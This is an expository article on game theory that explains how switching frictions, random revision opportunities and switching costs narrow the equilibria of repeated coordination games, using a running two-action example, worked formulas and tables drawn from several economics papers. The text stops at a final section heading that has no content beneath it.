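# How switching frictions and inertia select equilibria in repeated coordination games

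## What problem are switching frictions meant to solve?

In a coordination game, each participant does best by choosing the same action as the others. Examples include drivers picking a side of the road, firms choosing a technical standard, depositors deciding whether to leave their money in a shaky bank, and people deciding which social network to join. Such games usually have several self-sustaining outcomes, called equilibria. If everyone drives on the left, nobody gains by switching to the right alone, and the same holds if everyone drives on the right. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, describes each equilibrium well but often gives no reason to expect one rather than another. Economists call the search for such a reason equilibrium selection.

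One line of research on equilibrium selection starts from the fact that people cannot always change their actions when they like. A factory owner has a machine with years of life left in it, a shopkeeper has to pay to reprint her price list, and a typist keeps to the keyboard she learned on. These obstacles are called switching frictions, and the resulting tendency of actions to persist is called inertia. Frictions can slow people's adjustment, but in some models they also leave only one equilibrium in a game that would have many if players could switch freely.

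### Two actions, two equilibria

*Fast Equilibrium Selection by Rational Players Living in a Changing World* (Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner, 2001) illustrates the problem with a two-player game in which each player chooses R or L. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the other's are the mirror image.

| | Opponent plays R | Opponent plays L |
|---|---|---|
| Playing R yields | 3 + B | 2 + B |
| Playing L yields | 0 | 4 |

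A higher value of the payoff parameter B makes R more attractive relative to L. In an application, B might represent the state of technical knowledge or the price of oil.

When B is zero, a player whose opponent plays R earns 3 by playing R and 0 by playing L. If the opponent plays L, she earns 4 by playing L and 2 by playing R. Both players choosing R is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no player gains by changing only her own action, and so is both choosing L. Both equilibria are strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone is worse off. She loses 3 by deviating from R and 2 by deviating from L.

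Both equilibria are strict, which makes it hard to rule either one out. Theorists have proposed many refinements, which are extra conditions meant to exclude implausible equilibria. A common kind requires an equilibrium to survive when players occasionally make mistakes. Both equilibria pass, because a player who strictly prefers her action still prefers it if mistakes are rare enough. Burdzy and colleagues observe that most refinements fail to single out one equilibrium in games like this, and that those that do don't all select the same one.

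How confident must a player be that her opponent will play R before R is the better choice? Suppose she puts probability p on it. Playing R then yields p(3 + B) + (1 − p)(2 + B), which simplifies to 2 + B + p. Playing L yields 4(1 − p). R is the better action when 2 + B + p is larger than 4 − 4p, that is, when

B > 2 − 5p.

The 5 in this formula is how much R's payoff advantage over L grows when the opponent plays R instead of L. The advantage is 3 + B against R and B − 2 against L, so the difference is 5 at every value of B. Because the difference is positive, the game has strategic complementarity, meaning that an action becomes more attractive as others become more likely to take it.

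The formula implies that if B exceeds 2, R is a player's best choice even if she is certain that her opponent will play L. If B is below −3, L is her best choice even if she is certain that her opponent will play R. These ranges are the dominance regions of the one-shot game, where there is no coordination problem. When B is between −3 and 2, both strict equilibria exist.

Most discussion of how to choose between the two equilibria has focused on two criteria. An equilibrium is Pareto-dominant if it gives every player more than the other equilibrium does. Each player gets 3 + B when both play R and 4 when both play L, so R is Pareto-dominant only when B exceeds 1. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten defined an action as risk-dominant if it is the best reply to an opponent who plays each action with probability one half. Setting p = 1/2 in the formula shows that R is risk-dominant when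 B > −0.5.

| Payoff parameter B | Strict equilibria | Risk-dominant | Pareto-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −3 | both on L only | (L is dominant) | |
| −3 to −0.5 | both on R, both on L | L | L |
| −0.5 to 1 | both on R, both on L | R | L |
| 1 to 2 | both on R, both on L | R | R |
| above 2 | both on R only | (R is dominant) | |

When B is between −0.5 and 1, the criteria conflict. At B = 0, both players would rather be at L, where they each get 4 instead of 3. If they could talk beforehand, a promise to play L would be fairly believable, because a player who secretly meant to play R would also want her opponent to play R (she would get 3 rather than 2) and so would have no motive to lie. But L yields nothing if the opponent plays R, while R yields at least 2 whatever the opponent does. A player who has no idea what her opponent will do, and so treats both actions as equally likely,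 expects 2.5 from R and 2 from L. Such doubt is hard to dismiss in a large population of strangers, where no conversation can include everybody.

Risk-dominance fixes the degree of doubt at one half, which is a convenient benchmark. *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) provides a finer measure. An action is p-dominant if it is best whenever the opponent is expected to take the same action with probability at least p. The smallest such p is the confidence that the action requires. In the running example, R requires a confidence of (2 − B)/5, so at B = 0 R requires 0.4 and L requires the remaining 0.6. As B rises towards 2, the confidence that R requires falls to zero. Risk-dominance is the special case in which an action requires a confidence of no more than one half.

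### Why playing again does not settle the matter

Repeating the game increases the number of equilibria instead of narrowing it to one. Suppose the same two players meet for ten rounds at B = 0, and each can change her action in every round without penalty. Take any schedule of ten actions, such as one beginning R, L, L, R, and suppose both players follow it whatever has happened so far. A player who departs from it in some round loses 2 or 3 in that round and changes nothing afterwards. Following the schedule is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that the strategies are best replies to each other after every possible history. There are 1,024 such schedules, compared with two equilibria in the single-round game, even without counting equilibria that rely on threats.

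If the game is repeated forever and the players are patient, threats widen the range further. The folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, shows that almost any average payoff can arise in equilibrium, provided the game can produce it and each player gets more than she could secure against a hostile opponent. In the example, a player can secure 2.4, because an opponent who plays R with probability 0.4 holds her to 2.4 whichever action she takes, and no other mixture holds her lower. The theorem therefore allows equilibria in which each player averages 4, 3, or barely more than 2.4.

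Lagunoff and Matsui (1996), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, trace the difficulty to the assumption that all players move simultaneously. A player may stay at the worse equilibrium only because she expects the others to stay there, and with simultaneous moves she cannot show them on her own that she will switch. Their earlier paper, *An "Anti-Folk Theorem" for a Class of Asynchronously Repeated Games*, calls the folk theorem's multiplicity of equilibria, in some types of game, an artifact of perfectly synchronized timing.

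The same problem appears in economies with very many participants. Frankel and Pauzner (2000), in *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings*, study workers who choose between manufacturing, where a worker's output rises with the number of workers in the sector, and a sector such as agriculture, where it does not depend on that number. Frankel and Pauzner point out that if everyone could change sector at every instant, the dynamic model would be just a series of unconnected static ones. The whole workforce could then move from agriculture to manufacturing overnight only because everyone expected it to.

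Frankel and Pauzner also separate two easily confused questions. The first is whether an economy can have two steady states, one with everybody in agriculture and one with everybody in manufacturing, each of which persists if the economy starts there, and it is not very surprising that it can. The second, the one that matters for prediction, is whether a given starting point allows more than one future. Expectations unrelated to payoffs can change what happens only if it does. In that case, workers have no better basis than an outside economist for guessing which future the others expect, and if their guesses differ, the outcome may not be an equilibrium of any kind.

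### What frictions add

Suppose that only some players can change their actions at any moment. The others keep playing the actions they chose earlier, so the players who are choosing now must take those actions into account. This turns a series of separate games into one dynamic game with a state, which is a summary of everything from the past that still affects payoffs.

The contents of the state depend on the setting. When two players take turns, the state is the current action of the player who is not moving. In a large population, it consists of the state of play X (the share of players currently on R) and the current value of B. If changing actions costs money, the state also includes a player's own last action, because that determines which of her options carries a charge.

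The indifference formula still applies, with one change to the meaning of p. A player who chooses now will keep her action for a while, called the lock-in period, and will meet many opponents during it. With B constant, she should play R if B exceeds 2 − 5p, where p is now the average share of R players she expects to meet before she can next revise, with earlier meetings counting for more. A player who cared only about the present would use today's X as p. A player who looks ahead has to forecast how X will move, so she needs a theory of what everyone who chooses after her will do.

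Switching frictions do not guarantee a single prediction, but they give the theorist a basis for making one. Part of what a player needs to know is already settled when she chooses, and the rest depends on people who will soon be in the same position.

### Where inertia comes from

The literature uses the word "inertia" for several different things. They have different consequences, and results about one do not automatically hold for another.

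In the models of Frankel and Pauzner and of Burdzy and colleagues, the obstacle is a timing friction. Switching is free, but a player can switch only when she gets a revision opportunity, which arrives at random, at a rate k, and independently of everyone else's. The average wait is 1/k. If k is 0.5 per year, a player waits two years on average, and the chance that she still has not been able to revise after four years is about 14 per cent. A larger gain from switching does not make the next opportunity arrive sooner. Guimaraes, Machado and Pereira (2020) survey this class of models in *Dynamic coordination with timing frictions* and suggest that the random opportunities may represent when a busy manager gets round to reconsidering a procedure, when an investment matures, or when an old machine breaks down. Lagunoff and Matsui add population turnover, in which newcomers replace those who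 leave and make an irreversible decision on arrival.

With a switching cost, by contrast, a player may change her action whenever the rules of the game allow her to move, but she pays a fee c for each change. Lipman and Wang (2000), in *Switching Costs in Frequently Repeated Games*, use the fee to represent the expense of setting up or shutting down a plant, the "menu costs" of changing prices, and the difficulty of going from one complicated routine to another. They regard adding a small fee as a natural test of how robust the standard repeated game is.

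Whether a player pays the fee depends on how long she expects the benefit to last. Suppose B = 0, payoffs are amounts per year, and the fee is 1. A player on L whose opponent is on R gains 3 a year by switching, so she recovers the fee after four months. If she can revise monthly and expects her opponent to be back on L next month, she will stay on L, because a month's gain is only 0.25. Lipman and Wang stress that even a tiny fee outweighs the gain from a single period once the periods are short enough. They also show that a small fee can reduce the number of equilibria from many to one in some games and increase it from one to several in others.

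The two obstacles also differ in when players move. Random revision opportunities spread decisions out, so that at any moment only a few players are choosing, and two players who meet have almost certainly chosen at different times. Burdzy and colleagues say that their result depends crucially on this. A fee does not spread decisions out, so if switching becomes worthwhile for everyone, everyone may switch together. Frankel and Pauzner mention a hybrid model by the economist Paul Krugman, in which workers may move at any time, but at a cost that grows with the rate at which workers in general are moving.

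Habit can also keep a player from switching, even when she can switch at any time and pays no fee. She repeats her previous action, or gradually moves towards actions that have been doing well, without predicting what others will do next. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population of this general kind, in which actions become more or less common according to their current success and random "mutations" keep disturbing the pattern.

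It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone which of these is at work. Guimaraes and colleagues cite the QWERTY keyboard as a classic case of history influencing coordination, but it could have survived because people rarely choose a new keyboard, because retraining takes effort, or because nobody has given it much thought. They also cite an American trade publication from 1918 that recommended pink for boys and blue for girls. Many people now suppose that the convention was always the reverse, and may not notice that it is a convention.

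The best-known uniqueness results, by Frankel and Pauzner and by Burdzy and colleagues, combine random revision opportunities with payoffs that change over time, and neither relies on a fee for switching. In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003) prove a different result for static games without switching frictions, in which players receive slightly noisy private signals of the payoffs.

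### Choices already made and choices still to come

A player who is about to lock herself in has to consider two groups of people, whom Burdzy and colleagues call old and new opponents. An old opponent still holds, when she meets him, an action he chose before she made her choice, while a new opponent has chosen since. The backward effect is the influence that actions others chose earlier and still hold have on her choice, whether she observes those actions or has to infer them. The forward effect is the influence of her beliefs about what others will choose during her lock-in period. An old opponent becomes a new one as soon as he revises his action, because his new action then matters to her instead of his earlier one.

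Suppose an engineering firm must choose between two incompatible design programs, R and L, and will keep its choice until its computers need replacing. Let B be zero, so that R is worthwhile if, on average over that time, more than 40 per cent of the partners with whom the firm exchanges files use it. At present 30 per cent do, and this backward effect alone favours L. But some of those partners will replace their computers before this firm does. If the firm expects them to pick R, the average share over the life of its own machines may well pass 40 per cent, making R the better choice despite its present minority. If it expects them to pick L, the case for L gets stronger. The firm can in principle look up the present share, but the future share depends on decisions by other firms, each of which will make the same sort of forecast about the firms that choose after it.

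In a market of thousands of firms, the firm's purchase makes no noticeable difference to any of this. With only two firms it matters, because the second must take the first's purchase as given when its turn comes to choose.

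## How much do past and future choices count for a player who is locked in?

The engineering firm choosing a design program knows that 30 per cent of its partners use R today, but it has to guess what they will use later. The weight it should give this guess depends on how often firms can choose again and how much they care about the future. Burdzy and colleagues' model lets us calculate the weights exactly.

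The population is a continuum, with so many players that no single one affects any total. Each period has length Δ, a small fraction of a year. In each period, a player gets a revision opportunity with probability kΔ, whatever her current action. The payoff parameter B then moves a little, and each player has probability mΔ of being randomly paired with another. Paired players play the two-action game once, using their current actions. Everyone observes B and the state of play X as they evolve, and discounts future payoffs at the rate r.

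Players don't choose their partners, so the chance of meeting an R player is X. In the running example, R's average advantage over L in a meeting is B − 2 + 5X. A player has to forecast how X will change but cannot influence it.

### Why the discount rate is r + k

A player's choice today affects her payoffs only until her next revision opportunity. She can then switch for free, so her earlier action no longer matters. Today's choice therefore affects her payoff from a meeting s years from now only if no opportunity has arrived by then, which has probability e^(−ks) when the periods are very short. Discounting multiplies the payoff by a further e^(−rs), giving a total weight of e^(−(r+k)s). She therefore acts as if her discount rate were r + k, as Guimaraes and colleagues also point out.

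If the firm's computers last ten years on average and it discounts at 5 per cent a year, then k = 0.1, r = 0.05, and the impatience ratio r/k is 0.5. The weight on a future payoff halves in less than five years at the combined rate r + k = 0.15, compared with about fourteen years at the discount rate alone.

With B constant, the total advantage of choosing R now is

m ∫ e^(−(r+k)s) (B − 2 + 5X_s) ds,

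where X_s is the state of play s years from now and the integral runs from zero to infinity. The matching rate m scales the whole expression and so cannot change its sign. The expression is positive exactly when B > 2 − 5p, where p is the average of X_s with weights proportional to e^(−(r+k)s). This is the p in the indifference formula for a player who looks ahead.

A higher k shortens the player's own horizon, but it also makes everyone else revise sooner. If r is zero, these effects cancel exactly, so how far a player must look beyond today's X does not depend on k. If r is positive, it depends on r and k only through the ratio r/k.

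### Who chose before whom

Burdzy and colleagues count a third group besides old opponents (earlier choosers) and new opponents (later choosers). These same-time choosers picked their current actions in the same period as the player picked hers.

Just after a player chooses, nearly everyone she meets chose before she did. With k = 0.1, about 61 per cent of the population have still had no chance to revise after five years, 37 per cent after ten and 14 per cent after twenty. Leaving aside those who chose at the same time as she did, the expected numbers of earlier and later choosers she meets before she can revise again are equal.

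During each lock-in period, a player expects to meet as many opponents who chose before she did as opponents who chose after. She and her opponents get revision opportunities at the same rate, so in a meeting drawn at random from her whole life, without knowing when either player last chose, each is equally likely to have chosen first. She therefore expects equal numbers of earlier and later choosers over her lifetime. Since all lock-in periods look the same in advance, she also expects equal numbers within each one.

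A direct count gives the same answer. The chance that she still holds her action after s years is e^(−ks), and the chance that a given opponent has not revised is the same. She meets people at rate m, so the expected number of meetings during her lock-in period with opponents who chose before her is the integral of m·e^(−2ks), which is m/(2k). The expected total number of meetings in that period is m/k, twice as many.

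Past and future choices count equally only if everybody revises equally often, but the length of a commitment need not be random. If every computer lasted exactly ten years and purchase dates were spread evenly over time, half of a firm's meetings would still be with earlier choosers. If a firm's partners revise at twice its rate, only a third of its meetings are with earlier choosers, so buyers of unusually durable equipment have more reason to think about what others will do next.

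### Players who choose at the same moment

Players who choose at the same time as a locked-in player saw the same payoffs and the same X as she did, but she could not infer their choices from either. If a fraction f of the population revises in each period, these players account for f/(2 − f) of the meetings she expects during her lock-in period. Those who last chose before her and those who choose after her split the rest equally.

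| Share of players revising each period | Earlier choosers | Later choosers | Same-time choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.5% |

When everybody revises in every period (f = 1), the model is the ordinary repeated game with simultaneous moves, and past and future choices do not affect the payoff from the current one. In the model of Burdzy and colleagues, f is kΔ, which goes to zero as the periods get shorter. If computers last ten years and a period is one month, f is less than 1 per cent.

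Burdzy and colleagues note that if f were not small, several equilibria could reappear at some payoffs. If everyone who can revise in a given period picks R, some of them will meet each other, which makes R a better choice for each of them. Their joint move also raises X, which could lead the people who choose next to pick R too. When periods are short, meetings within the group are too rare to matter. To rule out the effect on later choices as well, Burdzy and colleagues need the jump in X to be small compared with the random movements of B in the same period.

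### The weights once players discount

A player has equal numbers of meetings with earlier and later choosers, but she tends to meet the earlier choosers sooner. With k = 0.1, her meetings with earlier choosers come on average five years after her choice, and those with later choosers fifteen years after it. Discounting at rate r therefore reduces the value of meetings with later choosers more, so earlier choices count for more.

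To find the weights, discount each meeting and take earlier choosers' share of the total. The discounted number of meetings with them is the integral of m·e^(−(r+k)s)·e^(−ks), or m/(2k + r). The discounted number of all meetings is m/(k + r). Dividing gives

weight on earlier choosers = (k + r)/(2k + r),

weight on later choosers = k/(2k + r).

Burdzy and colleagues do not state the weights in this form, but they follow from the expressions in the proofs of their theorems. For the firm with k = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the weights on past and future choices are 0.15/0.25 = 0.6 and 0.1/0.25 = 0.4.

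If players are perfectly patient, r is zero and each weight is one half, however long the lock-in. Short lock-ins also make the weights nearly equal. A player who can revise about once a month and discounts at 5 per cent a year puts 50.1 per cent of the weight on earlier choosers. As r/k grows without limit, all the weight moves to the past. This can happen because players care only about the present, or because revisions are so rare that, even at an ordinary discount rate, payoffs are heavily discounted by the time many others have changed their actions.

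Revision opportunities arrive regardless of what a player is doing, so the people who have not yet revised remain a fair sample of today's population. The share of R players among them stays at today's X. Writing F for the share of R that she expects among the later choosers she will meet, with earlier meetings again counting for more, the p in the indifference formula becomes

p = X(k + r)/(2k + r) + F·k/(2k + r).

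The X term is the backward effect, and the F term is the forward effect. The engineering firm, with B = 0 and X = 0.3, needs p to exceed 0.4.

| Impatience ratio r/k | Weight on earlier choosers | Weight on later choosers | R is worthwhile if F exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 90% |
| without limit | 1 | 0 | (never worthwhile) |

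In this example the required F rises by ten percentage points for each unit of r/k. Once the ratio reaches 5, the firm has no reason to go against the current majority, even if it is sure that every later chooser will pick R.

### A known past and a believed future

No firm can turn an observed 30 per cent into 50 per cent by believing in it, but F has no such anchor.

If the firm with r/k = 0.5 expects all later choosers to pick R, then p = 0.18 + 0.4 = 0.58 and R is the better program. If it expects them all to pick L, p is only 0.18 and L is better. If B stays at zero and every firm holds the optimistic belief, each one picks R when its turn comes. X then rises, which gives the firms that follow an even stronger reason to pick R, so the belief comes true. The pessimistic belief would have come true in the same way.

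In a large population with observed play, multiple equilibria can arise only through the forward effect, provided that too few players choose at the same time to matter. If F were fixed, p would be a definite number and each player would have one best action, except at exact indifference. The limit of complete impatience has much the same effect because it gives F no weight. Frankel and Pauzner find that with constant payoffs, the set of conditions that allow more than one equilibrium shrinks as r/k rises and disappears in that limit.

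The backward effect can still make history matter. At B = 0, completely impatient players choose L if they start from X = 0.3 and R if they start from X = 0.5. The population's final state therefore depends on where it starts, but only one path is possible from each starting point.

This division of labour requires that players can see X and that the group is large. Players who cannot see X must also form beliefs about the past, and those beliefs may differ. In a small group, a player has some control over F rather than only guessing at it.

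### A model with no backward effect

Akihiko Matsui's 1998 paper, *Multiple Lenders and Credit Squeeze*, analyses a model in which past choices have no weight. Burdzy and colleagues compare it with their own. Players move one after another, each chooses once, and a payoff parameter changes at random from one period to the next. A player's payoff comes only from her interaction with the person who chooses immediately after her. A lender who will be repaid only if the next lender puts in fresh funds is in roughly this position. For such a player, p is just the probability that her successor will pick R.

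Matsui shows that this game is equivalent to a static game with incomplete information, of the kind that Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied in 1993. In their game, two players choose once, simultaneously, after each receives a slightly noisy private signal of the payoffs. A player does not know her opponent's signal but knows that it is probably close to her own. Similarly, a player in Matsui's sequence does not know what payoff parameter her successor will see, but knows that it will be close to the one she sees now. Suppose, with the payoffs of the running example, that everyone picks R above some cutoff value of B and L below it, and that B is as likely to rise as to fall before the next move. A player at the cutoff then believes that her successor will pick R with probability one-half. She is indifferent only if the cutoff is 2 − 5/2 = −0.5, the value at which R becomes risk-dominant.

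No such equivalence holds for the large-population model, because the actions of earlier choosers affect payoffs. Two players who see the same B may have good reason to choose differently if one faces a high X and the other a low one. Reasoning about what players would do at nearby values of B can determine how later choosers will behave, but it does not apply to the half of a player's opponents who have already chosen.

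Burdzy and colleagues work out how wide a range of B is left without a prediction if one applies the static method anyway and looks for cutoffs in B alone. Suppose lock-in periods are very short, everybody is currently on L, and a player chooses when B is just above the cutoff. During her lock-in period B is about equally likely to be above or below the cutoff, so she expects half of the later choosers to pick R. None of the earlier choosers play R, so p is one quarter, and R is worthwhile only if B exceeds 2 − 5/4 = 0.75. If everybody is currently on R instead, the same reasoning gives p = 3/4 and establishes L only when B is below −1.75. The method therefore gives no prediction between −1.75 and 0.75. Narrowing that gap requires working out how later players' choices depend on X as well as on B.

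## Why are timing frictions alone not enough in a large population?

Suppose B never changes and everyone knows its value. A player who can see X then only has to forecast what later choosers will do. Economists studied this case before they added changing payoffs, partly because it bears on the old question of whether a poor agricultural country stays poor because of where it started or because nobody expects anything else.

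Matsuyama (1991), in *Increasing Returns, Industrialization and Indeterminacy of Equilibrium*, studied this question in an economy whose manufacturing sector has increasing returns. People choose a career when they enter the workforce and cannot change it later. If newcomers replace leavers at rate k, the share of workers in manufacturing changes as it would if long-lived workers got revision opportunities at rate k. Matsuyama found that history alone cannot in general determine where the economy ends up. Self-fulfilling expectations often make a "takeoff" into industry possible, although some economies are in an underdevelopment trap that they cannot escape this way.

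### Two forecasts that come true

The running example shows how both outcomes can be possible from one starting point. Suppose that from now on everyone with a revision opportunity picks R. After s years, a fraction e^(−ks) of today's L players will still be waiting for an opportunity, so the state of play will be

X_s = 1 − (1 − X)e^(−ks).

Let w be the weight on earlier choosers, (k + r)/(2k + r). Every later chooser picks R, so F is 1 and a player choosing now has a p of 1 − w(1 − X). R is at least as good as L for her if

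B ≥ −3 + 5w(1 − X).

If everyone picks L instead, X_s is Xe^(−ks) and p is wX. L is then at least as good as R if

B ≤ 2 − 5wX.

When the impatience ratio r/k is 0.5, w is 0.6. The path to R is an equilibrium when B is at least −3X, and the path to L is an equilibrium when B is at most 2 − 3X. We only need to check the first player's choice, because on either path X moves in the direction that makes the same choice more attractive to later players.

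| State of play X | Only the path to L | Both paths | Only the path to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B below 0 | 0 to 2 | B above 2 |
| 0.3 | B below −0.9 | −0.9 to 1.1 | B above 1.1 |
| 0.5 | B below −1.5 | −1.5 to 0.5 | B above 0.5 |
| 1 | B below −3 | −3 to −1 | B above −1 |

The engineering firm, with B = 0 and X = 0.3, is well inside the band where both paths are equilibria. There can also be equilibria in which the population starts moving towards one action and later turns back. On each of these paths every player correctly forecasts what the others will do, so, as Guimaraes and colleagues point out, there is no strategic uncertainty, or doubt about the other players' actions. The friction makes X move gradually, but it gives players no reason to choose one correct forecast over another.

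At any X, the width of the band is 5 times the weight on later choosers, which is 5(1 − w) or 5k/(2k + r). The band therefore widens with patience, from zero under complete impatience to 0.83 at r/k = 4, 2 at r/k = 0.5 and 2.5 under perfect patience. The one-shot game has two strict equilibria over a range of width 5, from −3 to 2, so timing frictions remove at least half of the indeterminacy at any given X. They do this because a forecast cannot change what earlier choosers are already playing.

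Iijima and Oyama (2025), in *Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics*, show that multiple equilibria can occur in a large finite population as well as in a continuum. In their example, one action always gives a payoff of c, and the other gives a payoff equal to the share of the population using it. Players observe that share exactly. If r/k is 0.5 and c is between 0.4 and 1, the rule "take the second action if at least this share already does" is an equilibrium for a whole interval of thresholds, however large the population is. For very small groups, Ambrus and Ishii (2015), in *On Asynchronicity of Moves and Coordination*, give conditions under which staggered moves alone lead to a unique prediction.

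Differences between people can also remove the multiplicity. In *Ruling Out Multiplicity and Indeterminacy*, Herrendorf, Valentinyi and Waldmann use a version of Matsuyama's model to argue that economists overstate the problem when they assume that everyone is alike. In the running example, suppose each player has her own fixed B, with values spread evenly over a range of width W. If everyone's p rises by 0.1, at most a further 0.5/W of the population switches to R. When W is greater than 5, this share is smaller than the rise in p that caused it, so two different forecasts cannot both come true. But this requires large differences between players. The two strict equilibria coexist over a range of B exactly 5 wide, so with W above 5 some players must have a dominant action.

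### Krugman's cost of moving in a crowd

In *History versus Expectations*, Krugman (1991) asked Matsuyama's question using a different friction. Workers can move between sectors at any time, rather than waiting for a random opportunity, but moving costs more when many others are moving too, so they spread out their moves.

The same method works with the running example's payoffs, treated as yearly amounts. Let q be the present value of being on R rather than L. People move until the cost of moving equals q, so X rises at the rate γq, where γ measures how easily the economy absorbs movers. When q is negative, people move towards L. The value q itself changes over time according to

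dq/dt = rq − (B − 2 + 5X).

Both actions give the same payoff at X = (2 − B)/5. The population's movement near this dividing point depends on the roots of λ² − rλ + 5γ = 0. If r² is at least 20γ, the roots are real and the population moves steadily away from the dividing point, towards R if it starts above and towards L if it starts below, so history determines the outcome. If r² is less than 20γ, the roots are complex and the equilibrium paths wind around the dividing point. Both final outcomes are then possible from a range of starting points on either side of it, and expectations determine which one occurs. History still determines the outcome from starting points outside that range.

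For a general strength of complementarity β in place of 5, history alone decides if r² is at least 4βγ. Expectations therefore matter when people are patient, when the benefit of joining others is large, and when the cost of moving is low. At ordinary discount rates, expectations are irrelevant only if adjustment is very slow. At a rate of 5 per cent, history alone decides in the example only if γ is at most 0.000125. With B = 0, R's advantage is never more than 3 a year, so q cannot exceed 60, and at that γ less than 1 per cent of the population would change action in a year.

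Still, Krugman's friction can eliminate the range of multiple outcomes at a finite discount rate, which random revision opportunities cannot. With random opportunities, everyone who gets one switches even for a tiny gain, so X leaves the dividing point at full speed as soon as people expect it to. Under Krugman's friction, a small gain attracts few movers, so X leaves the dividing point so slowly that impatient people have little reason to act on a forecast of where it will end up.

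### Which outcome can survive a change of expectations?

When several equilibrium paths exist, some may be more robust than others. In *An Approach to Equilibrium Selection*, Matsui and Matsuyama (1995) used this difference to choose between the two outcomes in a model of random matching with timing frictions and constant payoffs. They asked which outcomes a population could leave, and which it could reach, purely because expectations had changed.

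The answer uses two properties of a population state, defined in *Monotone methods for equilibrium selection under perfect foresight dynamics* (Oyama, Takahashi and Hofbauer, 2008). A state is absorbing if every equilibrium path that starts close enough to it converges to it. It is globally accessible if, from every starting point, at least one equilibrium path converges to it. An absorbing state is uniquely absorbing if no other state is absorbing.

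Suppose B = 0.5, r/k = 0.5 and everyone is on L. If everyone is expected to switch to R at the first chance, the first player to choose has a p of 0.4. She switches because B is above zero, the threshold at that p. The same forecast also justifies switching from any higher X, so all-R is globally accessible. Now suppose everyone is on R and expects everyone to switch to L at the first chance. The first player to choose has a p of 0.6 and would pick L only if B were below −1. She stays on R, and so would everyone else, even though this forecast is the most favourable to L. All-R is therefore absorbing, while all-L is not, because an equilibrium path leads away from it.

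The test selects R here, although L is Pareto-dominant. If B is between −1 and 0 at the same r/k, the test selects neither state, because both are absorbing and neither is globally accessible.

| Impatience ratio r/k | All-R is globally accessible | All-L is globally accessible |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | B above −0.5 | B below −0.5 |
| 0.5 | B at least 0 | B at most −1 |
| 1 | B at least 0.33 | B at most −1.33 |
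| 4 | B at least 1.17 | B at most −2.17 |

As r/k goes to zero, the undecided range shrinks to the single point −0.5, where R becomes risk-dominant. This is Matsui and Matsuyama's result that, for a small enough friction, a strict equilibrium is uniquely absorbing and globally accessible if and only if it is risk-dominant. They measure friction by r/k, so greater patience has the same effect as shorter lock-in periods.

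The path itself produces the one-half in the definition of risk-dominance. When a very patient player is the first to leave L on a path to R, X passes through every value from 0 to 1, moving more slowly as fewer L players remain. The chance that she is still locked in falls in the same proportion, so every value of X gets equal weight in her calculation, and the average is one half. Discounting gives more weight to the early part of the path, when few others have joined her. At r/k = 0.5, this lowers the average to 0.4 and makes it harder to leave either state.

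Global accessibility is much weaker than a unique prediction, because it requires only that a path to R exists, and a population may not take it. With B = 0.5 and everyone on L, staying on L forever is also an equilibrium, because a player who expects no one to switch has no reason to switch. From any X up to 0.5, the paths to R and to L are both equilibria. Burdzy and colleagues likewise describe the model as having multiple equilibria, where only the risk-dominant state has certain stability properties. Their own model has a single outcome because B changes at random.

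The selection is worth taking seriously because changes in expectations can move the population in only one direction. In the example, optimism about R can carry the population away from L, but once X is above 0.5, optimism about L cannot bring it back. If expectations shift now and then, the population will probably end up at R and stay there. But players who know that expectations sometimes shift should allow for this when they choose, and players on a perfect-foresight path never have to. Oyama and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that, in games with strategic complementarity, the selection still holds when players may forecast wrongly, provided each player's forecast is consistent with the others being rational. A state that is both absorbing and globally accessible is then the only one the population cannot leave, but this result does not establish when, or whether,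 the population will leave any other state.

### More players and more actions

When a match has more than two players, the action selected need not be the best one against opponents who toss coins. Suppose that R pays v if both of a player's two partners also play R and nothing otherwise, while L always pays 1. If each partner tossed a coin, both would play R a quarter of the time, so R would be worthwhile only if v exceeded 4. On the path from L to R, however, a patient player gives equal weight to every share X of players on R between 0 and 1. Both partners play R with probability X², which averages one third, so v need only exceed 3. The partners' actions are correlated from her point of view because both are likely to play L early in the path and R late in it. Iijima and Oyama call the action that is best when every X is equally likely the Laplacian action. In two-player games, it is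 the risk-dominant action.

With more than two actions, risk-dominance no longer determines which equilibrium is selected. An action that is p-dominant for some p below one half is still selected, but many games have no such action. Hofbauer and Sorger extended the selection result to symmetric two-player games with a potential function, which rises whenever a player gains by changing her own action. The state that maximises this function is the only one that is both absorbing and globally accessible when discount rates are small. Oyama and colleagues extended this result to games whose best replies can be compared with those of a game with a potential function, as long as one of the two games has strategic complementarity.

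Some games with complementarity fall outside all these results. Oyama and colleagues give a three-player game in which players earn something only if they all choose the same action. When the friction is small, this game has more than one globally accessible state. Such payoffs are easy to construct. Suppose each match has one player from each of three large populations, A, B and C. If all three play R, the A and B players get 2.4 each and the C player gets 1. If all three play L, the A and B players get 1 each and the C player gets 5. Otherwise nobody gets anything.

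Suppose everyone is very patient and currently plays L. The A and B players begin switching to R immediately, and the C players begin when half of A and half of B have switched. In the move back from R to L, the C players begin immediately, and the A and B players begin when half of C has switched. The table gives the average payoff per match that the first player to switch in each population expects from each action.

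| Direction | First to switch in | New action | Old action |
|---|---|---|---|
| L to R | A or B | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| L to R | C | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| R to L | C | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| R to L | A or B | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Switching raises a player's payoff in every row, and raises it more for those who switch later, so the population can move in either direction. The players who gain most from the new outcome switch first, and the others follow once enough of them have moved. Both states are globally accessible and neither is absorbing, so Matsui and Matsuyama's criterion selects neither.

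## How do changing payoffs leave only one equilibrium?

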